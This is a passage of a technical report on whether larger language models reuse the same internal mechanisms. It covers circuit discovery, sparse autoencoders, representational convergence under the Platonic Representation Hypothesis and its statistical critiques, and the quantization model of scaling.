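# Do larger and more capable AI models reuse the same internal mechanisms more?

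## Features, circuits and how reuse is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which are numbers set by an automatic training process. Developers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those mechanisms, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

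Mechanistic generality is the degree to which the same internal parts do the same job across inputs, tasks, languages or models. The question is whether it increases as models grow. For example, a small model might use three separate sets of internal parts for addition, French grammar and recalling capital cities. A larger model might also use three separate sets, use some parts for all three tasks, or split the work among thirty narrower sets.

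Much of the detailed work has used toy or small models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues that insights from small models carry over to unexamined large ones if the same mechanisms recur, and that otherwise each model and each task needs its own investigation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which is about image models, describes the two extremes. If features recur widely, researchers might compile a "periodic table of visual features". If they don't, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that those models stop changing every year. The difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor or control a future system by looking inside it.

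### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel and call it the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream is a running sum:

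stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's stream. A layer has several heads working in parallel.

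The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each (such as setting negative values to zero), and compresses the result back to the stream's length. The entries in the longer list are called neurons. An activation is the value that a neuron or other such part takes when the model runs on a particular text.

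This report uses "component" for an attention head or a whole MLP block, which are much coarser units than neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models with roughly one to four billion parameters. One has 234 components and another has 1,188, while the models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block but on entirely different neurons inside it, so a claim about reuse means little unless the unit is specified.

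### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French". Networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features with no obvious connection. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

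Superposition is one explanation, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in tiny networks, for instance with five features and two dimensions. Five directions can be spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, with each feature read by how far the activation points along its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a cut-off at 0.35 picks out only the active feature. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19 and the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the same cut-off picks out only the inactive one. The scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, so two are rarely active together.

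A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A language model's residual stream may have thousands of dimensions, so it could hold a great many features with modest interference. This makes reuse harder to measure, because a neuron that fires on two tasks may be representing two unrelated features.

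### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of connected components, such as attention heads, neurons or features, that together cause a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the small model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the circuit the paper describes, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

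The search for a circuit begins with two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then reruns the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved value. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component was carrying information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows how much each one affects the answer, usually measured by the difference between the two answers' logits.

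Patching can also run the other way, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. Corrupting part of a clean run shows whether the model needs that part, while restoring part of a corrupted run shows whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back. If an answer needs two heads together, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one has no visible effect. Wang and colleagues found cases of this second kind in GPT-2, where backup heads copy the name only after the usual heads are disabled.

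The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. Replacing the English sentence with its Italian translation would identify the parts of the model that track language, but might miss those that recall the fact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changes in the corruption method and the metric can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

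Exact patching is slow, since every component needs its own run on every prompt. For 1,188 components and 1,000 prompts that is about 1.2 million runs, and for 350,000 neurons it is 350 million. According to *AtP* (2024), the largest models may have billions of parts to test. Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes when an activation changes slightly:

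estimated effect = gradient × (patched activation − original activation)

One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every part on a pair of prompts (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023).

Attribution patching is less accurate than exact patching because its formula extends a straight line from the starting point, whereas the true effect follows a curve. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the non-linear steps after the patched part, and corrects for it with a second-order term that measures the curvature. A later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), patches a small sample of parts exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the others. Another common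 refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Most comparisons of circuits across tasks or models use some form of attribution, so the circuits they compare are estimates.

A researcher turns scores into a circuit for each prompt by keeping the highest-scoring parts, such as the top 10%. Li and Subramani define a task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of the per-prompt circuits, such as half.

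Researchers test a circuit by ablation, removing its contribution and measuring how much performance falls. The crudest version sets the activations to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a part's usual output. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each activation with its average over a reference set of sentences, which removes what varies between sentences and keeps what is constant. An average can also be unnatural. If a part's activations lie around a circle, for example, their average is at the centre, where none of them falls.

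Removing any large set of parts damages a network, so Li and Subramani also ablate a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks for comparison. They also measure specificity, which is how much more a task's performance drops when its own circuit is removed than when other tasks' circuits are removed. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 40 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 10 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero would mean that the "addition circuit" matters no more to addition than other tasks' circuits do.

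### What a sparse autoencoder does

Because of superposition, researchers have to separate features before they can compare them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

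Training needs no labels. The researcher runs the language model on a large body of text and collects activations from one place in it. In the version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) set out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, an encoder turns each activation x, with N numbers, into a longer list z, with D numbers, and sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

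x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Each d is a direction in the model's activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of activity in z, which pushes most entries to zero. Without the second term, z could simply copy x, because it is the longer list, and the dictionary would be uninformative. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

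A latent is one entry in this dictionary. The SAE does not label its latents, so a person or another language model infers what each one represents by looking for a common property in the passages where it is most active. Some latents match features that the model uses, but others may not, since a direction can help to rebuild activations without much affecting the model's behaviour. The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, D. Scaling laws that relate reconstruction error to D can guide this choice, but a count of latents is still not a count of the model's features.

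### Four senses of generality

With these tools, researchers have gone looking for generality in four places.

| Sense | What stays fixed | What changes | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across inputs | Model and task | The prompt | One prompt's circuit with the circuit common to most prompts |
| Across tasks | Model | The task | Two tasks' circuits, or the harm that ablating one does to the other task |
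| Across languages | Model | The language | The heads or latents that matter for each language |
| Across models (universality) | The text or task | The network, trained separately | Features or circuits with the same role in each network |

Results in one row do not carry over to another. A component may be active on every addition problem because the model uses it for addition or because the model uses it for everything, and measuring reuse across inputs does not distinguish the two. Two English-language tasks may share the components that handle English, but that does not show whether the model uses the same components in French. Universality can also occur without any sharing between tasks, since two models might each develop the same fifty separate circuits for the same fifty tasks.

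Universality also needs its own measurements. Within one model, a researcher can check whether the same head appears in two lists. But the fifth head in layer nine of one network has no natural counterpart in another, so researchers have to match parts across networks by what they do.

In every row, finding a component in both lists is weaker evidence of reuse than showing that it does the same job in both tasks. An attention head can contribute to two tasks in different ways, and only a closer look at its behaviour will reveal the difference.

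### Overlap, chance and size

The most common measure of sharing is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items two sets have in common by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Values in between are easy to misread. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33, and they need to share about 67 to score 0.5.

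The chance baseline is the overlap score expected from two unrelated sets. In a model with 1,000 parts, two random sets of 100 share about 10 parts, because each part has a 10% chance of being in each set. Together the sets cover about 190 parts, so the baseline is 10/190, or about 0.05. In general, for random sets that each hold a fraction p of the parts, the baseline is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.18 at 30% and 0.005 at 1%.

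This matters when comparing small and large models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), for example, compares the ten most important attention heads for French with the ten for German in models of different sizes. Ten heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model, so the chance baseline falls as the model grows. A study that keeps the top 10% at every size has a constant baseline, but its circuits grow with the model. The simple formula can also underestimate chance overlap. If a scoring method favours MLP blocks on every task, circuits will overlap for that reason alone. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

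Scale means a model's parameter count or the computation used to train it. The two don't always rise together, since a small model can train for a very long time. Capability is how well a model performs. Larger models are usually more capable, so a difference between a small model and a large one could come from either scale or capability. If the small model cannot do the task, the "circuit" found in it may also be only the mechanism it uses to guess. Comparing a base model with a version of the same size that has had further training helps to separate the effects of size and capability, as does following one model through training, where the parameter count stays fixed while computation and capability rise. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of up to 27 billion parameters and a few older commercial ones, so claims about any trend should be limited to that range.

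Researchers hold three broad views of how model size affects reuse. The first is that larger models converge on shared mechanisms, so that the same parts serve more purposes and separately trained models come to resemble each other. The second is that larger models use their extra capacity for specialised features, with separate representations for increasingly narrow properties. The third is that architecture and training affect reuse more than size does. Each view could be right about some of the four senses of reuse, because these can change independently.

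## The view that larger models converge on shared mechanisms

The idea that separate networks develop the same internal parts predates today's large language models. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which covers both universality and reuse across tasks. They had found curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, in four image models with different designs. The same models contained high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other and seem to help locate the edges of objects. Nobody had expected high-low frequency detectors, so their recurrence is harder to explain as researchers finding what they were looking for.

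Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Both detectors are simple and sit in early layers, which may not be typical. A neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same images, so a correlation between neurons in two models doesn't establish that they detect the same thing. For better evidence, researchers would need to characterise several features in detail, find them in many models, and show that the weights connecting them have the same structure in each.

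This claim does not mention model size. The best-known argument that growth itself brings convergence came four years later.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models grow and train on more data and more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of activations that a model assigns to an input. Two models are aligned if inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other, even if the models use different neurons or numbers of dimensions. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows in that both record the same world, so a model that learns from photographs and a model that learns from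 text should come to represent it in similar ways.

The mathematical version assumes an idealised world of separate events, in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. In its best possible representation, the inner product of two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

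PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If "beach" and "sea" each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.5%, their PMI is log(0.005/0.0001), or about 3.9. If the two words appeared independently, it would be 0. These probabilities are the same whether each event is represented by a picture or a caption, so a model trained on pictures and one trained on captions have the same target.

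In real data, images and text don't correspond one-to-one. A caption omits most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that their result does not strictly hold in such cases, and suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely models' representations can align. In a preliminary test, language models' representations of captions aligned better with vision models' representations of the images when the captions were more detailed.

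Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could push models towards this target as they grow, one of which is the number of tasks. A model that only has to tell dogs from cats could rely on ear shape, fur or the usual background. If it must also name the breed, judge the distance and describe what the animal is doing, fewer representations will work. Predicting text involves many tasks, so this pressure should be strong for language models. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper, also treats task diversity as the key factor in convergence. Huh and colleagues think limited energy might drive specialised systems towards shortcuts of their own, whereas the theoretical paper argues that it could remove superfluous activity and make models more alike. The pressure from the number of tasks acts through the training data and objective, so parameter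 count has no separate role in it.

Capacity is the pressure toward convergence most directly tied to model size. If there is one best representation, large models can come close to it and therefore to each other, while small models may each miss it in a different way. This assumes enough data, good optimisation and training objectives with similar best solutions.

But a larger model can also fit the same data in more ways, so extra capacity could just as easily make models diverge. Huh and colleagues respond that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and they suggest that this simplicity bias strengthens with size. The online essay *An Ontology of Representations* objects that this treats a preference for simplicity as a guide to truth. The objection applies to the claim that models converge on an accurate representation of reality. It is weaker against the claim that they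 converge on each other, since a shared preference for simplicity would be enough to make them alike even if it led them all to the same mistake.

### Why a general circuit can cost less than memorising

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism for simplicity bias in small networks. In grokking, a network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then starts to get the new ones right after much more training.

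Their main task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50 the answer is 37. There are 12,769 possible questions, and a network can either memorise the answers it sees in training or learn a method that works for all of them. Both approaches give perfect accuracy on the training examples, so accuracy alone can't favour one. Weight decay can. This common training technique adds a penalty for large parameters:

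total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction loss keeps falling as the correct answer's logit rises, so it pushes that logit up while the penalty shrinks the parameters. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logit with a smaller norm. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the less efficient one.

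Memorising takes more resources with every example, while a general method takes the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose memorising takes one unit per example and the general method takes 1,000 units. Memorising then takes a fifth as much as the general method for 200 examples, but five times as much for 5,000. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two methods take the same amount the critical dataset size. Above this size, if the general method is also slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches to the general method later, which is known as grokking.

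To measure the norm that each method needs for a given logit, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough real examples for the general method to take over. The norm rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others. The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small part of the data, an effect they believed nobody had reported before. This happened in their tests, with a sharp drop in test accuracy around the critical size whatever the strength of the weight decay, and further tasks gave similar results. Near the critical size, a few networks (at least 6 clear cases in 200 training runs) settled on a mixture of the two methods, and one of them reached 83% accuracy on new questions.

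The argument fails when there is too little data, because memorising then requires a smaller parameter norm than generalising. Some tasks have so few possible inputs that even the full set may be too small. Facts such as people's birthdays follow no rule, so no general circuit can produce them. Parameter norm also can't be the whole explanation, because grokking occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, has a similar effect to weight decay. They also note that their theory leaves out other constraints, including interference between circuits.

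Language models are a harder case because spelling, grammar and arithmetic each contribute part of a good prediction, and no single circuit predicts the training text perfectly. This makes it difficult to define when one circuit produces the same output more efficiently than another. Grokking depends on a general method being clearly more efficient than a memorised one, whereas a language model may have many circuits of intermediate efficiency.

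The experiments also varied the amount of data while using one-layer transformers throughout, so they do not directly test the effect of model size. They support the view that more data favours general circuits, which applies to larger models only to the extent that they train on more data. The circuits also generalise only across inputs to one task. By the same logic, one circuit that served two tasks might be more efficient than two separate circuits, but Varma and colleagues did not test this.

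### How alike are the representations?

Huh and colleagues tested convergence by comparing nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 images, they listed the ten images that each of two models represented most similarly to it. The alignment score is the average share of images that the two lists have in common. They
applied this measure to 78 vision models, grouped by performance on 19 classification tasks. The models that did well on the most tasks were the most alike, while weak models varied more.

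This evidence concerns capability more than parameter count. Of the 78 models, 49 had the same architecture, a small network called ResNet-18, but were trained on different images, some of them synthetic. Poorly chosen training images could make a model both weak and unusual without changing its size.

The comparison between vision and language models is more striking, because the models were trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those in the vision models. The score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten, since each list covers 10 of the 1,023 other items. The models were therefore much more alike than expected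 by chance, but still mostly different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

The researchers first used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models match in the similarities they assign to every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. They found only a very weak trend. They argue that exact agreement on unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may be unimportant. That is reasonable, but it makes the evidence for convergence depend on what counts as similarity.

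### How size inflates similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when there is nothing in common to measure. Their argument starts from how CKA works. Suppose n inputs go through two models with widths d_x and d_y, where width is the number of activations recorded for each input. The cross-covariance C is a table with one entry for every pairing of a dimension in the first model with a dimension in the second. Each entry measures how far those two dimensions rise and fall together. Then

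CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖C_X‖ × ‖C_Y‖)

where C_X and C_Y are the corresponding tables within each model, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If the models are unrelated, every entry of C should be zero. In a finite sample, though, two unrelated dimensions will show some correlation by accident. When all dimensions have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, each squared entry averages 1/(n − 1), and the table has d_x × d_y entries. The expected total, which Gröger and colleagues call the null interaction energy, is therefore

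expected ‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

When the widths are well below n, the CKA denominator is about √d_x × √d_y. For two models of equal width d, the chance baseline is then d²/(n − 1) divided by d, or roughly d/n, so doubling the width about doubles the score for two unrelated models.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with L_A and L_B layers give M = L_A × L_B comparisons, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected difference is at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures how much the chance scores vary.

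Neighbour overlap has a much smaller baseline. If each list contains k neighbours, two unrelated models share, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of them, whatever the models' width.

The table below gives an example with 10,001 inputs and ten neighbours, assuming that the CKA scores of different layer pairs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Two unrelated models | Smaller pair | Larger pair |
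|---|---|---|
| Width of each model | 100 | 500 |
| Layers in each model | 12 | 48 |
| Expected ‖C‖² | 1 | 25 |
| Chance CKA for one pair of layers | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pairs of layers compared | 144 | 2,304 |
| Expected gain from taking the best pair | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Chance CKA for the best pair | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| Chance neighbour overlap for one pair of layers | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The larger models appear more than twice as similar, although neither pair has anything in common. In real networks, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so choosing the best pair of layers raises the score less. Width can have a much larger effect. The comparisons of vision and language models used 1,024 inputs, and model widths ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of inputs. The d/n approximation breaks down at the larger widths because CKA cannot exceed 1. In simulations with unrelated data,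 CKA approached 0.8, while neighbour overlap stayed below 0.1.

Measured CKA can overstate similarity even when two representations do resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the amount the representations have in common and the number of inputs both stay fixed, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows.

### What survives the correction

Their remedy is to measure chance directly. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong partner, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this hundreds of times. The score that only 5% of these runs exceed becomes the new zero:

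calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues had used. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already corrects for some of the chance similarity, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The correlation for neighbour overlap barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. A test with video and text gave the same pattern.

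So the evidence that overall similarity grows with capability largely disappears, though all 204 pairs remained more alike than chance on both kinds of measure. The main result of Huh and colleagues also survives, because it used neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues present their work as a refinement and propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours. But when they used a form of CKA that responds only to distances between very close items, most pairs were no more alike than chance, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how near they were.

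*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The trend might therefore disappear under CKA because CKA is global or because it depends on numerical similarities.

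To separate these explanations, You et al. built a global measure that ignores distances. It compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees. After calibration, this score also rose with model capacity, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

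The two measures are less independent than that conclusion suggests. When no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Tree overlap therefore also partly measures neighbourhoods, which may explain some of the very high correlation. You and colleagues note that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

Their results on distance are more informative. They kept the same links but gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

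weight = exp( −|log(length in X) − log(length in Y)| / τ )

The lengths are first put on a common scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39. At τ = 0.01, a 1% difference has nearly the same effect. At this stricter setting, alignment fell to 5.8% of its original value for neighbours and 5.5% for trees. A stricter test inevitably lowers the score, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about the effect of growth. More importantly, the upward trend with model capacity also flattened. Larger models were more alike in which items they grouped together, but there was much less sign that their distances were also more alike.

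Both studies used 12 language models from three families first released in 2022 and 2023, and mostly measured them on image captions, so they offer no direct evidence about newer models or about how models represent proofs or computer programs. The choice of inputs could matter a good deal. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the data and the model, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully. It also notes that researchers still don't agree on what the supposed common representation is.

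### Similar representations, different computations

Even perfect alignment would not show that two models share mechanisms, because these scores compare activations, not the steps that produce them. For example, two models adding 36 and 59 might both, at some layer, represent the problem as similar to other sums that come to 95. One might have added the digits and carried the 1, while the other combined a rough estimate with a memorised table of final digits. Their neighbour lists would match, but the second model would have no counterpart to the first model's carrying circuit.

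Networks that use the same method can also differ in the details of their mechanisms. The general solution to modular addition uses waves of a few frequencies. Varma and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting point determines which version of the solution it finds, and that some frequencies may be more efficient than others. A description of the algorithm in one network could then apply to another, even though a list of the neurons or weights that implement it would not.

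Comparing individual features gives more direct evidence about mechanisms than similarity scores do. Researchers match the latents of sparse autoencoders from separate models, and Anthropic has reported that a larger model shares a higher proportion of its features between languages than a smaller one. But two models could contain the same features and connect them differently, which is why Olah and colleagues also asked for the weights between features to match.

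## The view that larger models add ever more specialised features

A larger model might use its extra capacity for narrower abilities, so added capacity doesn't necessarily make models more alike internally. For example, a small model might learn common grammar and the capitals of large countries, while a larger one also learns the rules of cricket and the format of Norwegian phone numbers.

The best-known version of this view began as an explanation of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size or training data. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as a power of its parameter count, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that the smooth curve is an average over many abrupt gains.

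### From rare skills to a smooth curve

Their theory divides what a network can learn into discrete skills, or quanta. One skill might retrieve a single fact, while another carries out an algorithm. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and training produces the most useful skills first. A larger network therefore has every skill that a smaller one has, plus some rarer ones. The theory also assumes that the share of predictions that depend on a skill falls as a power of the skill's rank:

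p_i = c / i^(1+a)

Here i is a skill's rank, starting at 1 for the most common, a is a positive number, and c is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If a is 0.5, the first skill is useful 1,000 times as often as the 100th.

Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is u if the network lacks the skill and v if the network has it. A network with the n commonest skills then has an average loss of

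L = v + (u − v) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The last bracket is the share of predictions that depend on a missing skill. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation to this sum:

p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + … ≈ c × ∫ i^−(1+a) di, from n to infinity = (c/a) × n^−a

The avoidable loss, L − v, is therefore proportional to n^−a. If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, so

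L − v ∝ (N/C)^−a ∝ N^−a

With a = 0.5, a network needs four times as many parameters to halve its avoidable loss. Returns diminish because each new skill uses as many parameters as a common one but helps with fewer predictions.

Limited data has a similar effect. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, it can learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)) from D training examples, and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

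The theory implies that the average skill is reused across a smaller share of inputs as a network grows. The skills' shares of predictions add up to 1, so in a network with n skills the average share is at most 1/n. The common skills are still used for as many predictions as before. The theory also implies that two well-trained networks of the same size should have the same skills, which is a kind of universality.

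### How well language models fit the theory

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. As the researchers widened the network from 10 to 500 neurons, it went from failing to succeeding at individual subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, while its average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism works on data built to have the structure the theory assumes.

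For real text, they used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six sizes, so halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. The seventh and largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters outside its embeddings, did not fit the curve.

Individual tokens fitted the theory less well. On some, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because gradual learning with no discrete skills could produce the same curves. They say that assuming skills are discrete is probably their riskiest assumption, and they accept that a larger network might learn altogether different things instead of adding to a fixed list of skills.

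The researchers also tried to identify the skills. If two predictions rely on the same internal module, changing that module's parameters should affect both, so the gradients of their losses should be similar. The researchers grouped 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions by this similarity, and many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The theory predicts that group size should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the prediction but also with any value of a from about 0.04 to 0.44. The method also assigns each prediction to a single skill, which the results for individual tokens suggest is usually wrong. Because the researchers applied it only to the smallest model, it provides no evidence that larger models have more groups.

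*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, whereas Michaud and colleagues assumed one. In Brill's account, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Under some conditions, loss depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate the data. Extra capacity then makes existing skills more precise and need not add many new ones.

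### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, seem to let researchers count features directly. If larger models have more features, representing their activations should require larger dictionaries.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested this at OpenAI on GPT-4 and smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. Their autoencoders keep the k most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. For a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, they fitted this formula to dictionaries with n latents:

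error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what a researcher would get by guessing the average activation every time. With 32 active latents per token, the formula simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

| Latents in the dictionary | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
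| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A dictionary 128 times larger removes less than a third of the total error, and according to the formula, no dictionary with 32 active latents can get the error below 0.20.

Gao and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, again with 32 active latents. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence from dictionaries for the view that larger models have more features.

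Newer open models follow the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on three sizes of Qwen3. The best dictionary for the 1.7-billion-parameter model explained 79.6% of the variance in its activations, while the best for the 8-billion-parameter model explained 74.3%.

But a larger model could be harder to reconstruct without having more features. It might use more features at once on each token, in which case 32 active latents would capture less of the activation. In one of Koriagin and colleagues' comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a dictionary with 32 active latents per token explained 68% of the variance, while one of the same size with about 100 explained 76%. The two autoencoders also differed in design, so sparsity may not account for the whole gap. Still, the gap was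 larger than the gain from making the dictionary eight times bigger with the same training budget, which raised the variance explained from 65% to 71%. A comparison at a fixed number of active latents can't distinguish a model that has more features from one that uses more of the same features on each token.

### The size and cost of current dictionaries

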